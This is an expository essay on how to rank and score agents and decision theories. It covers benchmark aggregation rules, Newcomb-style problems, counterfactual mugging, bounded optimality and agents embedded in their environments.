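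Cycles are less common in a typical comparison than the number of subjects with a cycle somewhere suggests. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 83 small sets of models with 42 combinations of measures. Majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for cycles before publishing a ranking and, if there is no overall winner, reporting the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group.

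A rule that is vulnerable to extra entrants may resist other kinds of manipulation. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. They assumed that such training makes the model the best at those tasks and affects nothing else. For 4,507 models on a benchmark of 24 reasoning tasks, the median answers were:

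| Rule | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 |
| Average score | 13 |
| Median score | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 |

Mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats, and it gives the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties. Pairwise majority is easier to manipulate because a model that comes first in just over half of the tasks beats every rival, however badly it does in the rest. Under mean win rate, ranking near the bottom in the other tasks lowers the model's score because it loses to thousands of rivals there. But the study kept the list of rivals fixed. If developers could enter extra models, mean win rate might be the easiest rule to exploit. For example, B's designer could exploit it by entering four weak algorithms.

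### Different winners in different contexts

A single ranking can also hide that different algorithms are best for different uses. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues studied this in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (September 2026), using maximal lotteries to compare ten language models on 8,742 prompts with preferences from three judges. GPT-5 was the Condorcet winner when they pooled all the prompts from a set of coding problems, but it had zero probability of being chosen for some individual prompts.

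The same pattern appeared in human votes from LM Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only winner for English prompts with no code, mathematics or detailed instructions. It was not among the winners for prompts with code but no mathematics, or for prompts with mathematics but no code.

Ma and colleagues therefore train a system to predict a separate lottery for each prompt. To test it, they calculated how far an opponent who knew the true preferences for each prompt could beat the predicted lottery. The opponent's chance of winning exceeded its chance of losing by an average of 0.380, compared with 0.423 against a single lottery over all prompts. The improvement is modest, so identifying the best model for a particular prompt remains difficult.

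Users who can recognise the environment in advance may not need a single winner. If they can recognise environment 1, they can run A there and C everywhere else, for an average of 56, which is better than any of the three algorithms achieves alone. They don't need to rank A against C. A designer who must install one algorithm before knowing the environment still needs an overall ranking, but the algorithms ranked could include a program that recognises environment 1 from its observations and switches between A and C.

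## Scoring an act, a policy or an algorithm, before or after it learns its situation

Two people can agree on the environments, the weights, the payoffs and the use of averages, and still rank the same agents differently. One may score single acts while the other scores whole policies or algorithms. Or one may take the average before the agent has observed anything, and the other after it has learned its situation. These differences often leave the ranking unchanged, but they can reverse it when the environment contains a predictor, because what an agent would do affects the situation it faces.

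### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whoever is choosing. An agent disposed to take only the opaque box then finds $1,000,000 in it 99 times in a hundred. An agent disposed to take both boxes finds the money there once in a hundred. Their average payoffs are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

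With the contents of the boxes held fixed, an agent in front of them gets $1,000 more by taking both than by taking only the opaque box. If the opaque box is full with probability p, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for taking it alone and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both, so the difference is the same for every p.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through two calculations, both of which take averages in the same problem, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. The first compares kinds of agent and lets the prediction change with the agent, while the second compares acts and holds the prediction fixed.

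A CDT agent uses the second calculation. If it knows that it will take both boxes, it puts p at about 0.01, so it values taking both at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000. Agents like it do average $11,000, but one-boxers average $990,000, far more than its $10,000 estimate.

In the first calculation, if the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxers average $1,000,000r and two-boxers average $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000. One-boxers do better whenever r is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. The $1,000 advantage in the second calculation is the same for every r.

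### When both boxes are transparent

In another version, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. A policy now has two parts, one for a full box and one for an empty box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four possible policies have these averages:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
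|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Once an agent has seen that the box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the full one is worth $1,000,000. The agent's choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares show that both kinds of agent therefore usually find the box empty, while an FDT agent, which takes only one box, usually finds it full.

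Suppose a thousand agents follow the first policy in the table and a thousand follow the third. About 990 of the one-boxers see a full box and leave with $1,000,000 each. About 10 of the two-boxers see a full box and leave with $1,001,000 each. The two-boxers are $1,000 ahead among agents who see a full box, but the one-boxers are ahead by an average of $979,010 among all the agents.

A story that begins with the agent looking at a full box describes only part of an environment, because it leaves out the 990 two-boxers who saw an empty one. A payoff table needs an entry for every algorithm, so the description of the environment has to cover what happens to any algorithm placed in it, including those that rarely see a full box.

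### The decision theorist as experimenter

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the two ways of scoring Newcomb's problem as two different experiments. In one the theorist varies the act, in the other the theory, and in both the theorist observes how well things turn out for the agent. On this view, decision theorists invent theories as engineers invent machines, then test them much as pharmaceutical researchers vary a medication and observe the disease. These are thought experiments, and the theorist deduces their results from the description of the problem.

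The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought game theorists relied too much on first principles. In one of his examples, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. People who follow a theory that treats the two answers as equivalent pick at random and match half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time. Schelling held that the rule that works best is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it. Greene likewise wants to measure results first and work out the foundations afterwards.

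In an experiment on acts, the experimenter controls for everything the act does not cause. Greene illustrates this with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Friday, a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicts that you will refuse the $1,000 bill he plans to offer you on Monday. Everyone who accepts the bill ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused it.

In an experiment on theories, the experimenter gives agents different theories, lets the predictor study each agent, and then compares their wealth, and one-boxers end up much richer.

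A third experiment suits evidential decision theorists. It varies the act and holds fixed only those things that the act gives no evidence about. The prediction is free to vary in the original problem, but not in the transparent version, where the agent can already see the contents. This experiment measures a correlation and not a causal effect, but Greene doubts that this would trouble someone who already accepts EDT. The three experiments support these choices:

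| What varies | What stays fixed | Original problem | Transparent version, full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Everything the act gives no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The theory | Everything the theory does not cause | Take one | Take one |

Greene knows of no experiment that would support taking both boxes in the original problem and one in the transparent version.

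The experiments in the first and third rows of the table both measure causal effects, but they favour different choices in Newcomb's problem because one measures the effects of acts and the other measures the effects of theories. The common description of the problem as a dispute between causal and evidential definitions of expected utility is therefore incomplete.

### Turning beliefs into an experiment

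Philosophers usually define a decision problem by what the agent believes, and beliefs may be false. In Robert Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. If that confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not get rich. So people who claim that one-boxers end up richer are assuming something about the predictor's actual accuracy, as well as about the agent's beliefs.

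Greene makes this assumption explicit with what he calls an *experimental resolution*, which has three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires, including its probabilities and its views about what causes what.
2. Specify a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that errors and limitations in them cannot affect the result.
3. Deduce how well different acts, or different decision makers, do on average in that situation.

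In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is 99% confident in the predictor is modelled as facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing then earns an average of $990,000, and two-boxing earns an average of $11,000.

Greene defends the second step by analogy with medicine, where nobody would reject a flu treatment for failing to help people who wrongly thought they had flu. For theories about ideal agents, the resolution should also remove limits on computing power. It should not reward or punish agents for the theory they use, a condition close to the definitions of fairness discussed earlier.

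Some problems, such as *Death in Damascus*, may have no resolution suitable for scoring acts. Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An agent that expects to stay should expect Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. Once it expects to flee, staying looks better. Each change of mind changes the situation that an experiment on acts would have to hold fixed.

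Theories are easier to score here. Agents that stay get nothing, and agents that flee lose $1,000. Suppose an agent can also pay $1 to let a truly random coin decide, which Death cannot predict. Agents that pay survive half the time and average $499,499. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent refuses the coin because it chooses as if it already had at least a 50% chance of escaping. Greene suggests, in CDT's defense, that an agent whose deliberation ends in a tie between Damascus and Aleppo needs some way to break the tie, and should pay for the one that Death cannot foresee.

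Greene does not think it matters much if experiments cannot resolve some problems. Someone might accept minimax regret when the probabilities are unknown, but that is no reason to use it when they are known. Similarly, we can use experiments where we can construct them, whatever we do elsewhere.

### The Smoking Lesion

Comparing people who already act differently is not enough to test a theory. In the *Smoking Lesion* problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of dying from cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking does not cause cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares assign a value of $1,000 to smoking and $1,000,000 to not dying of cancer.

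Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average $11,000 and abstainers $990,000, the same as two-boxers and one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but no smoker would have gained anything by abstaining.

Greene builds the experimental resolution from what the agent believes about causes. She believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. So in the resolution, some independent process gives the lesion to a fixed share of the population. If that share is half, the averages are as follows:

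| What the theory recommends | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |
| Abstaining | $10,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |

Smoking wins whether we vary the act or the theory.

If we assigned theories to people at random, as in a medical trial, the assigned theory would affect what the predictor does in Newcomb's problem but not who has the lesion in the Smoking Lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with binding promises. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because that makes the $1,000,000 much more likely. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because that would not improve its chance of survival.

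On the usual account, EDT agents abstain because abstaining would be evidence that they don't have the lesion. EDT's supporters reply with the *tickle defence*. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices the desire already has evidence that it has the lesion. Abstaining would provide no further evidence, so the agent might as well smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem treats EDT unfairly. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. For an EDT agent's beliefs to be accurate, it would have to live among people who use a different theory and not know that it differs from them. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem because other cases test EDT's use of correlations more fairly.

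### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

If the predictor rewards irrationality, as defenders of CDT maintain, the money tells us nothing about who chose well.

Greene replies that the predictor pays people whom she expects to take one box, whether or not they are rational. A predictor who paid for irrationality would reward, for example, someone who took both boxes out of superstition. Some people read remarks by Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis as this objection, but Greene thinks the three meant only that the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational. People who judge rationality by the effects of acts should then accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

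Yudkowsky and Soares consider a rule that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Someone could devise a problem that rewards only agents who follow this rule. Its success there would not impress anyone, because we already know the rule fails in most other problems. They argue that we cannot dismiss a new theory that does well across many problems on the same grounds, since whether that theory is rational is the question.

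These replies answer the charge that the predictor is biased, but they do not show that taking one box is rational. A causal decision theorist can still insist that we should score acts. Greene's reason for scoring theories is that rationality should not be a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we would expect the most rational to do best. A later section covers whether that expectation already assumes one side's view.

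Scoring acts can also produce bad results when there is no predictor. Greene mentions *Satan's Apple*, a problem by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many slices. No single slice changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so taking each slice is better than refusing it. An agent that always chooses the better act therefore takes every slice and loses Eden. A policy of taking only the first thousand slices does much better.

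### Scoring the algorithm behind a policy

An act has the same effects no matter how an agent chooses it. But as Greene notes, a theory's average success also depends on how much time and ability the agent has to apply it.

Suppose one program always finds the better of two options but needs two minutes, and another uses a rule of thumb that takes one second and is right 80% of the time. The better option is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing. Without a deadline, the exact program scores 10 and the quick one averages 8. With a one-minute deadline, the exact program scores 0 and the quick one still averages 8.

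We could describe this difference as one between policies if, like Russell and Subramanian, we count timing as part of the agent function. But if we record only which option each program would eventually choose, we miss why the exact program failed.

For agents with limits, Greene would fix a set of problems, a level of ability and a time limit, then rank theories by their weighted average success. For ideal agents, he would use the same scoring rule but remove the limits on ability and time.

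### When the experiment starts

An experiment on theories should start early enough to capture all the effects of adopting a theory. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can adopt a theory before the predictor studies the agent, so the choice of theory affects what is in the opaque box. But if the predictor set the box's contents before the agent was born, adopting a theory can't affect them, and a theory that recommends taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. Greene accepts this result. An experiment that started before the agent existed would test the process that produced the agent rather than the agent's own decision-making.

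Three earlier theories score plans from a time before the choice, but they differ in how they pick that time. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but he did not specify which time. In Newcomb's problem, the better plan is to take one box if plans are scored before the prediction, and both boxes if they are scored after it.

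Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" scores plans as of the moment it actually resolved to follow one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knew about the predictor in advance can resolve to take only one box and then do so, but an agent that first hears of the predictor while standing in front of the boxes has made no resolution, so it takes both.

Christopher Meacham's theory does not require an actual resolution. The agent follows the strategy it would have chosen with its initial credences, meaning the probabilities it would have assigned before receiving any evidence. The score of a strategy S is

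CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · u(w)

where ic(w : S) is the initial credence that world w is actual if the agent follows S, and u(w) is the utility of that world. Meacham leaves open whether to read the "if" causally or evidentially. Greene wants the causal reading, since the evidential one would recommend abstaining in the Smoking Lesion.

On the causal reading, a strategy's value depends on whether the predictor has already acted. An agent without any evidence can't tell, because it doesn't know today's date. Let m be the probability it assigns to the predictor not having acted yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, a strategy of taking one box rather than both gains about $1,000,000 if the predictor has yet to act, and loses $1,000 either way. It is therefore the better strategy only if m is above about 0.001. Greene sees no good way to work out m. He suggests that functional decision theory might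 avoid the difficulty, because it evaluates a choice by what would follow from a different output of the decision function, whenever the prediction took place.

### Counterfactual mugging

Scores assigned before and after learning something new don't have to conflict. For example, the program described earlier, which runs A in environment 1 and C everywhere else, has the highest score both before and after it observes which environment it is in.

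In other problems, no policy comes first on both scores. Vladimir Nesov describes one in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a near-perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega is completely honest and has just told you that the coin landed tails.

| Policy on tails | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Score from the start | Score after tails |
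|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy by $4,950 before the toss but worse by $100 after tails, because the two scores weight the environments differently. The score before the toss is the weighted average used in earlier sections. The score after an observation o averages the same payoffs over the same environments, but replaces each weight w(E) with the updated weight w(E | o). Before the toss, switching from refusing to paying changes the score by 0.5 × −$100 = −$50 in the tails environment and by 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 in the heads environment. After tails, the heads environment has zero weight, so only the $100 loss remains.

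Here, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. The earlier argument therefore fails, and making the best reply to every observation may not give the highest score when the agent is scored from the start.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents following CDT and EDT refuse to pay, and agents following UDT pay. UDT chooses its policy before it learns its situation, so it has the highest possible score at that point if its prior matches the scorer's weights. AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score for a similar reason. UDT's success in counterfactual mugging therefore follows from scoring before the evidence arrives, and someone who scores afterwards has no reason to count it in UDT's favour.

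Nesov rules out several easier reasons for paying. The game will never be repeated, and you could not have committed yourself beforehand because you had not heard of it. Nesov also stipulates that the coin would land the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other versions of you collect the $10,000.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offers a more realistic case. A company has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Another commenter would pay him, since the ticket was worth an expected $5,000 when he bought it. Others reply that this case differs from the original because you may want to keep Bob's friendship and encourage him to do the same again, and because nothing suggests that he would have kept the prize if you were unwilling to repay him.

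Repetition changes the problem. A thousand agents who each play once with their own coin gain about $4.95 million in total if they all pay, and nothing if they all refuse. Their designer therefore has a practical reason to make them pay, provided that they do not all share one coin toss.

In a symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

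| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, the policy with the highest score is to pay only on heads, and after heads it is to pay only on tails. An agent that follows whichever policy scores highest after it sees the coin therefore refuses however the coin lands and always gets nothing. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 either way. Always paying therefore dominates never paying, although each refusal saves $100 at the time.

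### Two kinds of blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *XOR blackmail*, an agent has heard a rumour of termites that would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a letter. She sends the letter only if either there are no termites and the agent would pay, or there are termites and the agent would refuse.

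Suppose one house in ten has termites. Agents who would pay receive a letter nine times in ten, only when their house has no termites, while agents who would refuse receive one only when theirs does.

| Policy | Average loss over all agents | Average loss among agents with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent holding a letter compares the figures in the last column, so it pays. Paying changes which agents get letters but doesn't protect the house, so agents that pay lose more on average. A CDT agent refuses, because its choice does not affect whether it has termites. Even after the letter arrives, which act scores higher depends on whether we compare acts by their effects or by what they indicate about the world.

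Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish damaging information unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and also harm the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, both CDT and EDT recommend paying.

If agents are scored before they learn whether they have been threatened, an agent that would pay loses $1,000, because it always receives the threat. An agent that would refuse loses an average of $1,000,000 × e, where e is the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay. Refusing is therefore better on average if e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, for example, refusers lose an average of $900. A refuser who does receive the threat still loses $1,000,000.

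### Which universes count

Whether scoring from the start favours paying in counterfactual mugging depends on what else is in the population. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines another predictor, "No-mega", who offers no choice and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega.

Suppose No-mega appears in a share q of universes and Omega appears in the rest. The scores from the start are then:

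- Pay: $4,950(1 − q)
- Refuse: $10,000q

Paying is better only when q is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. If q is 0.2, paying is worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. If q is 0.4, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing $4,000. So two people who both score from the start may disagree about paying because they disagree about which predictors exist.

Other commenters object that No-mega is only one of many imaginable predictors. If another predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who *would* have paid Omega, and appears as often as No-mega, the two cancel out, and paying is better again as long as Omega sometimes appears. But this objection also assumes particular weights for the predictors.

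A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* gives a simpler example, in which Omega asks whether you prefer red or blue and pays you $1,000,000 if you name the colour it likes. The best answer depends entirely on how common each kind of Omega is. The commenter considers this dependence a big flaw in UDT.

### Which state of knowledge to score from

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines the source of the two probabilities of 0.5 in the original calculation. They are those of someone who knows how the game works but not how the coin landed. In the story, you learn both at once, so you are never in that state.

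The choice of starting point can matter more than once. If No-mega appears in 40% of universes, each new piece of information changes which policy scores higher:

| What the scorer knows | Pay | Refuse | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither which predictor appears nor how the coin lands | $2,970 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| That Omega appears, but not how the coin lands | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| That Omega appears and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

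One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* defends the middle row by arguing that once Omega has appeared, the probability that it exists is about 1, while No-mega remains very unlikely. Another replies that an updateless agent is not supposed to use this kind of evidence. If the agent may update on Omega's arrival, it needs a reason not to update on the coin as well.

The argument for scoring after all the evidence is that if an agent knows exactly what each option pays, it should take the one that pays more. The $10,000 would be paid only in a course of events that did not happen, so an agent that cares about what actually happens has no reason to count it.

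The argument for scoring an algorithm before it learns its situation is that the algorithm produces more than one choice. If the coin lands heads, Omega decides based on what the algorithm would have done on tails, so a test that covers only tails misses part of the algorithm's effect. The argument is stronger in the symmetrical variant, where agents that score each choice after seeing the evidence get nothing whichever way the coin lands.

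This disagreement is partly about words. Both sides can accept that, before the toss, it is better to be an agent that will pay, and that anyone who could make a binding promise to pay should do so. They can still disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. But the disagreement is also about what to do, because the agent must either pay or refuse.

People who favour scoring from an earlier state of knowledge still need to decide what information to exclude. Using beliefs the agent really held may not help, because a person's childhood beliefs may have been badly mistaken, and few people would want to be bound by the policy that looked best then. The suitable state of knowledge seems to include how Omega's game works but not how the coin landed, and perhaps nobody has ever been in that state.

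The difficulty is greater if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd and, if the digit is even, pays $10,000 to any agent that would have paid had it been odd. The digit isn't random, and an agent with enough computing power could always have calculated it. To give each case a probability of 0.5, we have to score from the position of someone who understands the game but hasn't calculated the digit. We could also score from the position of someone who knows even less mathematics, who might prefer a different policy.

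CDT and EDT need no such starting point, since they use only what the agent believes when it chooses (including, for CDT, its beliefs about causes). UDT needs a prior as well, and two UDT agents with different priors may act differently even if they now agree about everything. Needing a prior is a small problem for an agent like AIXI, which has one built in. It is a bigger problem for a person, who may not have a definite prior to go back to.

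A designer has a natural time from which to score algorithms, which is when he or she decides which one to install. The designer can score each algorithm using what he or she knows then, such as how often the machine will meet predictors like Omega. If the coin toss comes later, algorithms that pay Omega score higher than those that refuse. If the designer already knows that the coin has landed tails and that the machine will play only once, refusing scores higher. The reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* hears about the game only after the toss, and so has no earlier decision of this kind to score from.

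## Scoring algorithms that run inside the environment

A designer choosing a program to install has to consider the effects of running it as well as the choices it makes. Suppose two programs make the same choice after every possible series of 40 yes-or-no observations. One looks up the choice in a stored list, which has about 1.1 trillion entries and fills about 137 gigabytes even at one bit per entry. The other computes the choice from a short formula, which needs almost no memory but takes longer and gives off more heat. A machine without enough memory for the list can use only the second program, but that program may be too slow if the machine has little time to choose.

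Other people may also read the code. A predictor with little computing power might be able to follow the formula but not a more complicated program that makes the same choices.

The wider definition of a fair problem requires the same payoff for any two algorithms with the same policy, so it excludes environments where the payoff depends on anything else about the algorithm. An environment that charges for electricity is therefore unfair, although most designers would want the score to include that cost. If the policy includes the timing of a choice, a fair environment can penalize delay, but its payoffs still can't depend on heat, memory use or whether the code is readable.

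### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian dealt with computing time by ranking the programs that a particular machine can run. For a machine M and a population of environments with weights p(E), a program l is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for M has a higher value of

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is the utility that results when l runs on M in environment E. This is the usual weighted average, but policies that no program on M can carry out in time are no longer in the competition.

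The machine's finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the highest score. Finding it is hard because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested a different standard in 1971. For each decision, the agent should do whatever amount of thinking gives the best result, taking into account the time spent thinking. But working out how much to think also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having the designer pick the program in advance, so the agent does not have to justify each step of its thinking.

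### Sorting mail against a deadline

Their main example is a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the current one. It can avoid this by acting on its best reading so far when the next letter arrives.

Russell and Subramanian use three rules to show how deadlines affect the choice of program. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, meaning that acting on its advice is worth 0.2 on average. The second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

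If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that will finish in time. With 6 seconds available, that is the 5-second rule. With no deadline and a penalty of 0.05 per second, the rules have net values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest is best. If the penalty is more than 0.1 per second, every rule has a negative net value.

The most realistic case is a deadline that could come at any moment. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. The 7-second rule then finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table also gives the scores if the deadline could fall at any time in the first 20 seconds:

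| Program | Deadline within 10 seconds | Deadline within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The cruder 5-second rule ranks above the more accurate 7-second rule with the shorter range and below it with the longer range. Neither rule has changed, and each would give the same advice if it had time to finish.

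Running the 2-second rule first helps if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays the better answer to 7 seconds. With these numbers, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. But in a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, at about six letters a minute, the best sequence achieved about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

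### Allowing for a faster machine

Small changes to the machine can change which program is bounded-optimal, so general results are hard to prove. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare the speed of algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

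V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster, and V* is a program's lowest payoff across environments of complexity n. In other words, once the problems are complex enough, l on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original. A second version of the standard uses the weighted average payoff instead of the lowest.

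Some exact programs fail this test. Suppose a problem of size n has a deadline of n² steps. A quick program finishes in n² steps and earns 0.8, while an exact program takes 2ⁿ steps and would earn 1 if it finished in time. To meet the deadline, the exact program needs a machine about 2,600 times faster when n is 20, and about 1.2 million times faster when n is 30. The required speedup keeps growing with n, so no fixed k is enough. But an exact program that takes 100n² steps passes with k = 100, although it also misses every deadline on the current machine.

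Passing the test is therefore a reason to keep working on a program or to buy better hardware, but not always to install it today. Russell and Subramanian's *universal program*, designed for unknown deadlines, is an example. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing at first, then runs the 2-second rule twice, then the 7-second rule.

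On a machine four times faster, the universal program has a result of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline falls within 10 seconds, it scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. But on the original machine, the universal program would take 11 seconds to finish the 7-second rule, so it would score only 0.16.

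The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. If a rival acts after t seconds, the first deadline on the list that is long enough is less than 2t seconds. Running the program for that deadline and all the earlier ones takes less than 4t seconds in total.

### When the environment runs the agent

Russell and Subramanian's agent runs on its own machine, which nothing in the environment can damage. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two steps.

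The first step places the agent's code and memory in the environment, but an outside computer still runs the code. At each time step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual one. The environment can therefore rewrite or destroy the agent.

Orseau and Ring note that when an environment can read an agent's code, no agent can be as good as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter's argument that every policy is undominated used environments that respond to what an agent does. An environment that can read code can also give different rewards to two programs that always do the same thing. If X and Y are different programs, one environment gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 1, and another does the reverse,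 so neither program dominates the other.

A weighted average can still rank the algorithms. If the weights favour simple environments, an environment that targets one long program will usually get little weight, because its description has to identify that program.

In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing. At that point the agent is just a pattern of bits in the environment, and its value satisfies

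V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ(t) · u(hs) + V(hs)]

The history h lists the agent's states so far, s is a possible next state, and hs is the history with s added. The sum runs over all possible next states, and ρ(s | h) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into s. The utility u(hs) lies between 0 and 1, and γ(t) is the weight of step t, with the weights summing to 1. The value of a history is the expected utility of the next step plus the expected value of everything after it. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among programs no longer than a chosen number of bits.

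The formula has no separate terms for actions, observations or computing time. If the agent thinks for too long, ρ describes what happens to it in the meantime. The only explicit limit is on the length of the initial program. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

One example of an algorithm running inside its environment uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent starts as a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart.

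Suppose one program never plans and has a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step. Another spends the first step working out where to hide, with a 30% chance of losing its heart during that step and no risk afterwards. If only the first three steps count, and count equally, the program that never plans scores 0.81 and the planner scores 0.70. If the first ten steps count equally instead, the scores are 0.59 and 0.70. Time spent planning lowers a program's score because the program can lose its heart while it plans.

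The formula is less helpful for choosing between real programs, because somebody has to supply ρ. Soares objects that ρ must already contain the scorer's beliefs about the environment, and explaining those beliefs is a large part of what a theory of embedded agents should do. Orseau and Ring agree that we have very little insight into ρ.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also places the agent inside an environment like the Game of Life, but scores it by *interactivity*. This is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. If the two lengths are 1,000 and 200 bits, the interactivity is 800 bits. A repetitive agent scores low because its behaviour is simple, and a random one scores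 low because its past does not help to predict its future.

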